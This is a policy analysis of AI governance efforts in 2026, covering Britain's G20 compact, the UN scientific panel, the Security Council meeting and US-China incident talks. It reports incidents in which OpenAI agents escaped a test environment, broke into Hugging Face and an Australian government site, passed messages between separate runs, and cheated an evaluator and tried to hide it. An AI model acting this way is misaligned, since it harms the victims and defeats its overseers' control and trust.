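On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was relying on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had received from the institute's directors the day before. The directors were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

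In the letter, the directors state that companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They call how far this will go "highly uncertain". They believe, also with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They add that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

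Burnham's other evidence was about misuse. He told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI tools had helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions. These are good reasons to strengthen cyber defences, but they do not show that people are losing control of AI, because the tools apparently did what the criminals wanted.

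The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
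4. AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles are the most useful, because a government could soon write them into law and outsiders could see whether it had. They would also go beyond the Seoul pledges, under which companies judge themselves. An expert working inside OpenAI might have noticed the forbidden internet access in May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the principle would need rules on what the expert may publish, because redactions like those Byrne complained of could otherwise hide almost all of the expert's work.

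Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the goal in the first principle, as the institute's own letter makes clear. The principle's practical effect depends on what happens if a developer cannot meet it, and Burnham has not said that such a developer would have to stop. The fourth principle is general enough for any government to accept, but it does not settle whether a freely downloadable model counts as being in the hands of bad actors.

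Burnham has proposed no standing body, capability threshold or penalty. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government says international agreement should come before a British AI law, although MPs want stronger oversight at home. The order is understandable, since a strict British law would reach few of the companies that matter, but Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet tested on itself. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

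King Charles III has meanwhile gathered companies around a separate set of ten principles. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others attended the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles say that humans must always control AI because the "stakes are ultimate", according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they are not meant to shape future regulation.

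### A year of negotiation

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish draft standards before then. Negotiations would run through 2027, and the leaders would meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November.

This timetable is quick for diplomacy but slow for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than six years to go from the General Assembly's resolution to signature. Shamir and Khullar cite METR's 2025 estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, agents would handle tasks more than three times as long by the time leaders reached Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act. Governments could start sharing incident reports or placing evaluators in companies without a summit, and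 Britain has offered other countries its institute's expertise in the meantime.

Leaders also have little time to act. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the prime minister's timetable could shift dramatically if his first four months in office are a guide. According to a Politico analysis summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, Burnham at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. He credits Sunak with founding the institute that now advises him. The institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, which suggests that a modest organisation with staff and a budget can preserve a leader's initiative better than a declaration can.

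### Washington, Beijing and a coalition of the willing

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of both countries. China signed the declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, and has objected mainly to rules that might limit its right to develop AI. It is therefore quite likely to agree to general principles, but unlikely to accept foreign experts inside its laboratories.

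Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Britain has been careful not to provoke him. *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured American officials that he would not target American technology companies. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the UN in September, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States and called for global rules, which Trump rejects.

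Some people close to the British government would rather begin with a "coalition of the willing" of middle powers, influential states that do not lead in developing the technology. Politico's analysis compares this with the coalition for Ukraine, which has spent almost two years designing a security arrangement that does not yet exist. A smaller group could agree on stricter terms, but like Trager's proposed body, it would need to use its markets or chip supplies to influence most of the leading developers.

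British officials have to choose between these options. A text weak enough for every G20 member to accept could repeat what happened in New Delhi. Gordon Brown's 2009 G20 summit is an encouraging precedent, but the leaders he hosted had already seen banks collapse and had an existing forum to enlarge.

Politico expects Burnham to open private talks in Miami rather than make any substantial move there. The setting offers him little help, since *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda and was treating the summit largely as an occasion for Trump and Xi to meet.

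## The United Nations and the 2026 call for an international AI institution

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new international institution for frontier AI. The United States and China did not sign the call. The signatories wanted a standing body that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reached dangerous levels of ability. Burnham's compact does not provide for a standing body. The UN already had two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, but neither could make rules or inspect anyone.

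### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Both bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a declaration that UN members adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created them with a single resolution in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

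The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly report and shorter briefs on new issues. It may inform policy but may not recommend any, and its mandate leaves out military AI. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. In the UN's climate panel, an obvious model, governments approve summaries line by line. That is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but a government that has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it later. The AI panel can publish faster and more freely, but governments can ignore it more easily.

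The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes Ressa's summary: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." The report also found that safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

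Much of this overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. The Panel's main advantage is that every UN member could vote on its creation, which makes it harder for a government to dismiss it as other countries' project.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all UN members, and companies, researchers and campaign groups can also take part. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under the Assembly's resolution, each Dialogue ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Governments are due to consult on "common understandings" around the second meeting, in New York in 2027. Governments could therefore use the Geneva meeting to compare positions, with the Panel's report available to them, but not to adopt rules.

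### The Panel's brief on loss of control

The Panel published its first brief on the day the leaders made their call. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said researchers had long thought this would require a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

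The Panel found all three in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents escaped their test environment, passed messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

The brief distinguishes this from errors caused by a lack of knowledge, which usually become less common as a system becomes more capable. A system with the wrong goal may become more dangerous as it gets better at reaching that goal. According to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents pursued a goal that nobody had assigned them, cheating on an evaluation. The Panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could stop more capable ones.

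The Panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is probably the brief's best argument for international cooperation, because it does not depend on any forecast of catastrophe. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the Panel of blaming a model for a company's failures. They argue that the system did what its developers had built it to do, because agents with a fixed goal, weak rules and no legitimate way to reach the goal will take harmful shortcuts. They warn against reading motives into the text that agents write, and they want legal liability to play a larger part. The Panel had discussed liability but noted the difficulty of proving what caused the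 harm, defining reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company.

The last of these is serious for catastrophic risks. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. Liability would give it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Liability could work well for accidents as small as the break-in.

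The critics are right that OpenAI's precautions failed, and the brief itself lists failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response. But the agents' behaviour still matters, whatever one thinks of their motives, because future precautions will have to withstand it.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the call in New York. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

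1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

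The wording is cautious. The first demand, for mandatory testing, is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to do so in their own countries. The third is for governments to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds.

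The original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The call stayed open for other leaders to sign, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it.

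No permanent member of the Security Council signed the call. The absence of the United States and China matters most, since companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The group still has some power because it includes the Netherlands and Germany, two of the chip-supplying countries that Trager counts on. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which Trager also counts on, did not sign.

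Personal contact between leaders helped assemble the group. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), Støre texted Carney to ask him to join. Støre, who spoke to the reporters from Ottawa after spending the day with Carney, said that Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on St Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

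The story comes from the leaders and their aides, who had some reason to appear decisive, but the speed is plausible. Such contact probably works best between people who already agree. Carney had suggested his own board for AI days earlier, so the message did not need to change his mind. Macron did not sign, although his government was about to bring AI before the Security Council. None of the reported messages or meetings was with Trump or Xi, whose absence weakened the call most.

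### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and called a meeting of ministers for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. That week, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate. Four years earlier, only five delegations had mentioned it.

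Four experts and executives spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each wanted:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for common ways to measure what models can do and how risky they are, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align, monitor and control them.
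- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, a system for notifying states of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
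- Clem Delangue of Hugging Face asked for companies to share full records of what their agents do. He thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he wanted more open-source AI to correct it.

All the proposals include incident reporting, which is the least demanding element. Amodei's request for verification was the most ambitious, since it would mean letting other states examine what a company or government is doing. In Xinhua's account, no one asked for a body that could order a company to stop.

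On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and opened public and non-public files, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Hugging Face break-in involved two American companies, but here an American company's agent had intruded on another country's government. Australian law alone could not have set the precautions in OpenAI's laboratory.

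The American position did not change. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted international bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own expertise, without a global regulator. Guterres had made almost the same statement in July when he urged governments to act quickly. Kratsios' premise is reasonable, but it is at least as good an argument for giving an international body technical staff and access as for having no such body.

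China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal attention to development and security. These proposals are compatible with a new institution but do not commit China to one. Russia's delegate wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France urged countries to write common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", in a speech published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (2026).

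A former chief of staff of the OECD complained in IPS Journal that the Council had invited three technology executives and Bengio, but no women and nobody from civil society. Apart from the delegates of member states, nobody from the global South spoke. Inviting Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, would have partly addressed this. The same critic also objected that the Council had ignored jobs, inequality and discrimination.

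The first complaint is stronger than the second. Companies whose products were under discussion supplied most of the evidence, and no independent specialist in law or public policy questioned it. But the Council's mandate is peace and security, and several members did not want it to take over other UN agencies' work. When the Council returned to AI on 24 November, it discussed drones and AI in war, which the Panel's mandate excludes. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes Guterres telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

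### The models that scholars have proposed

Researchers had worked on the design of such an institution for years before the call. *International AI Institutions*, a review published by the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, which cover scientific consensus, political consensus, coordination of regulation, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits.

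*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues including Bengio and Trager, narrows the options to four institutions. The table lists standard-setting and inspection separately, although the paper assigns both to one organisation, and it combines the paper's two kinds of joint project.

| Model | Usual precedent | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
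| Scientific panel | The UN's climate panel | Establish what is known about risks and benefits | Little settled science, and companies hold the data |
| Standard-setter | The Financial Action Task Force | Write safety rules that states put into national law | Rules date quickly, and states need a reason to join |
| Inspectorate | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Check that states and companies keep the rules | States and companies guard their secrets |
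| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do safety research together, or build and share advanced AI | Cost, access to models, and the spread of dangerous abilities |

The UN's Panel resembles the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. One critic in the Institute for Law & AI's review thought such a body was premature, because nearly two decades of international assessments had preceded the climate panel. Others warned that researchers would lack data. The warning about data has proved more accurate. The Panel published within months of its appointment, but its September brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR.

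A joint laboratory would solve the problem of access by doing the work itself. Ho and colleagues compare one version, which would hold advanced AI and distribute it safely, with the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Money is a greater obstacle now than it was then. CERN spends $1 billion to $2 billion a year, while US private investment in AI reached about $110 billion in 2024. A laboratory for safety research alone would cost much less, but it would still need the leading companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

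The institution the leaders called for would set standards, run some form of inspectorate, and be able to convene states in an emergency. Each function needs a different degree of consent from governments.

### What the institution would have to settle

The General Assembly could create a body by majority vote, as it created the Panel, and no state could veto it. But the Assembly cannot require states to admit inspectors. A treaty can impose that requirement only on the countries that ratify it. The Security Council can bind every UN member, as it did when it sent inspectors to Iraq in 1991, but any permanent member can veto such a decision. A practical approach would be for the Assembly to set up a body that writes standards and collects incident reports while willing states negotiate a separate agreement on inspections. This would not bring in the United States, but the institution could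 begin without it.

The Institute for Law & AI's review leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or by majority. Consensus would let a country block a finding against itself, which is the weakness in Trager's design. Under the "consensus minus one" rule of the OECD's convention against bribery, the country under review cannot block the report alone, but it can with the support of one other country.

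The Montreal Protocol's double majority would be harder to copy. A similar rule might require a majority of the countries that host leading developers and a majority of the rest. If the first group were only the United States and China, each would have a veto, since a majority of two is both. Widening that group to include countries that supply chips or host large data centres would remove the veto, but it would give the United States and China a reason to stay away.

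The rule could depend on the decision. Calling a meeting does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so the institution's head or a few members could have that power. For inspections, members could adopt the chemical weapons treaty's rule that only a three-quarters vote can stop a challenge inspection.

The leaders did not define the capability thresholds that would bring states together. Any test of whether a model has crossed a threshold will make mistakes. Suppose developers submit 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. It flags 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so only about a third of the flagged models are dangerous. Governments could tolerate 19 unnecessary meetings much more easily than companies could tolerate 19 unnecessary bans, so a threshold for convening states can be much cruder than one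 for stopping a developer.

Thresholds also go out of date. The Panel's July report estimated that the complexity of AI tasks doubles every four to seven months, so the institution would need the power to adjust thresholds without a new treaty, as members of the Montreal Protocol can.

Evaluators can test a finished model through the same interface customers use. They learn more if the company removes the safeguards, and even more if they can read training records and the logs of agents at work. The warning signs at OpenAI in May 2026 were inside the company, so tests of its released products would have missed them.

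Deep access is also the kind governments are least willing to give. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Ho and colleagues also expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult. National institutes could instead test their own companies' models by a common method and send the results to the international body. That would protect secrets, but other countries would have to trust each institute to report unfavorable results about its own industry.

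The British institute's budget, roughly 80 million dollars a year, is in the same range as that of the whole chemical weapons inspectorate. If states funded the new body, it could face the same problem the inspectorate had in November, when the United States had not paid its share. A levy on developers' revenue would be steadier. At 0.1 percent, a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars would pay 50 million. But if a few companies supplied most of the budget, they might gain influence over the body that judged them.

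Governments would also have to decide whom to send. The article in IPS Journal notes that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members are officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those that do have not given it power to investigate companies. Until more countries have an AI regulator, many members could agree to standards that nobody at home can enforce.

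### One body or several

In 2023 Altman and two colleagues proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that no single body could do the job and that a "regime complex" would emerge instead. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of them in overall charge. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, funds and smaller groups of countries.

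The paper gives three reasons to prefer this. First, military uses, scientific assessment and access for poorer countries call for different skills. Second, membership can vary, so a small group can move ahead where the whole UN would stall. Third, governments can start with informal agreements while treaties remain out of reach.

American opposition did not prevent the Panel's creation or the work of the network of testing institutes, because both were separate from any proposal for a global regulator. A single institution would have been easier to block and, later, to defund.

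The paper also acknowledges two disadvantages. Nobody coordinates the parts, so some tasks are duplicated and others are left undone. Dissatisfied countries can also use whichever body suits them, or start another. China's World AI Cooperation Organization may be an example, although it also serves countries that want help with AI and have received little from elsewhere.

By late 2026 the regime complex largely existed, and an official working on AI safety had to follow the Panel, the Dialogue, the summits, the testing network, the G7, the G20 and several declarations. Small governments cannot staff all of these. The case for one body is strongest for incident reports. Suppose four similar accidents happen in different countries, and analysts must see three to recognise the pattern. A single register would receive all four reports, but if each went at random to one of five bodies, the chance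 that any one body received three or more would be about 14 percent.

Incident reports and the definitions that make them comparable therefore need a common register. Science, research and help for poorer countries can stay spread across several bodies without much loss. The leaders' call allows this arrangement, since it asks governments to build on what exists. The Institute for Law & AI's review notes that states have increasingly preferred adapting existing institutions to founding new ones.

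### Whether binding rules have to wait for a crisis

In March 2026, six months before the call, Wilkinson and colleagues argued in a Chatham House paper that better summits or clearer principles would not solve the problem. They blamed the main players' incentives. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it has no reason to accept outside limits, and middle powers fear losing access to the technology. They concluded that rapid progress "may only become possible" when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. A crisis could speed up decisions and weaken vetoes.

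Their evidence includes the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to new international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2008, which led to the Financial Stability Board. Chernobyl illustrates both the speed and the limits of such reactions. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention did not provide for inspections of power stations, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on their safety until 1994.

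The paper's three detailed case studies are the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. All three begin with a crisis, so they cannot show how often governments reach agreement without one. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole, and the treaty banning biological weapons did not follow a biological catastrophe. A crisis also does not guarantee agreement, since the destruction of Hiroshima did not produce one in 1946. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale and accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance.

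The claim is more persuasive if limited to binding rules that both the United States and China would have to obey. The break-in at Hugging Face and the Australian intrusion led to a call for an international institution, a Security Council meeting and a great deal of diplomacy within three months, but Washington still did not accept a regulator. A worse incident might change that, but it might also lead each power to decide that it must control the technology before its rival does, as Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme.

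The most serious risks might not leave time for a conference, so waiting for a crisis would be a poor plan, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not recommend it. They found that crises produce better rules when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They want governments to prepare treaty texts they could adopt quickly, give testing institutes formal powers in an emergency, and set up lines of communication between rival states. They also want officials to prepare for arguments over what caused a crisis. The dispute between the Panel and its critics over whether to blame OpenAI's agents or OpenAI was a mild example, and the company had already admitted responsibility. If a government's own model had caused the damage, the facts might take much longer to establish.

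## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States and China did not join the leaders' call for a UN institution, but in September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. By early December, neither government had published a definition of an incident or a rule about when it must warn the other.

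### The hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to open a direct line. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular accounts, because a written message gives the reader time to think and is harder to mistranslate than speech. Operators staffed both ends day and night and sent regular test messages. They encrypted the traffic with random tapes used only once, so neither country had to reveal its own ciphers.

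The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading for the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war. Their 1963 hotline agreement had not required either government to send a warning.

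The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and aircraft practised attacks on them. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. The agreement prohibited specific acts, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships to simulate an attack. The navies reported incidents to each other through officers at their embassies and met every year to review them.

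Serious incidents became much less common, and the meetings continued through the hostile early 1980s. Captains on both sides feared collisions, and the agreement did not limit the size of either navy. Naval officers ran it, so it depended less on relations between the two governments. The endangered ship could see any breach, so neither side needed inspectors.

A hotline between two governments does not guarantee that either will answer. China and the United States have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

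### Geneva and Lima in 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the outcomes as modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials.

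In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made that decision. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to agree on red lines. One red line might be that no government acts on a warning from an AI system alone.

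The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. The Tsinghua centre's deputy director calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

### The three summits of 2026

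When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, the two countries' trade negotiators took over most of the coordination. Those teams already met often, which gave the dialogue a working channel, but it also brought AI safety into the same negotiations as tariffs and export controls.

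The first session took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng talked for about eight hours on subjects including a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations.

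On 25 September, at the end of the Washington summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The dialogue's next exchange was due by November. Both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

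The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Chinese officials still use the older term. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, referring soon afterward to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

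Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue, so it was probably the exchange that the White House had promised by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent and Trump made more striking claims the next day, after returning to Washington.

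### Published commitments and spoken ones

| Meeting | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Statement by China's foreign ministry |
| Washington, September 2026 | Super Intelligence Dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet, with the channel also announced by China |
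| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer coordination on safety risks, and AI under human control | Chinese account of Xi's remarks |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Bessent's claim about military decisions would be the most important of these if true. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that this agreement is not in any written statement released after the talks. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. Xi may have agreed in conversation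 to something his officials preferred not to write down, or Bessent may have given a general remark a more precise meaning.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him later in the same interview as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy this version by approving an operation once and leaving every later choice of target to software, whereas Bessent's earlier wording would require a person to take part in each choice.

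Even a person who approves every target may have little real control. If software proposed 1,000 targets in a day and one officer reviewed them around the clock, the officer would have less than 90 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would apply or monitor the understanding.

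### What an incident channel needs

A channel for AI incidents needs a shared definition of an incident, a duty to report one, named contacts on each side, and some protection for the secrets that a report might reveal. None of these publicly exists yet, though officials may have settled more in private.

The definition of an AI incident is the hardest part to agree on. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's Tribune, argues that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. A government could report an agent's escape because it happens at a particular time, but dangerous knowledge may spread for months without any single event to report.

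The two governments could begin with a narrow definition, such as any AI system that enters the other country's networks without permission, whatever its developer intended. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the victim had been Chinese. It would not cover an AI system that escaped human control inside its developer's own laboratory, although a warning would be most valuable at that point.

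Bessent has said only that either side should be able to send prompt warnings, not that it would have to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Under such an arrangement, a government could still keep an embarrassing accident secret.

A government can also report only what it knows. OpenAI did not link its models to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the break-in ended. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week. The channel therefore depends on laws that make companies report incidents to their own governments quickly.

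EconoTimes adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The 1963 hotline had operators on duty at all hours. An AI channel would also need specialists who could assess a technical report, because an intruding AI agent might copy itself to other machines while diplomats looked for someone to explain the report.

Protecting secrets is harder than it was in 1963, when the hotline's tapes protected the codes and the messages did not have to disclose how any weapon worked. To explain how an AI agent escaped, a government might have to describe a software flaw that the other side could exploit elsewhere. It could limit an alert to the affected networks, the time of the intrusion, and the signs that would help defenders recognise and block the agent. Neither government has published rules on what an alert should contain or how the recipient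 may use it.

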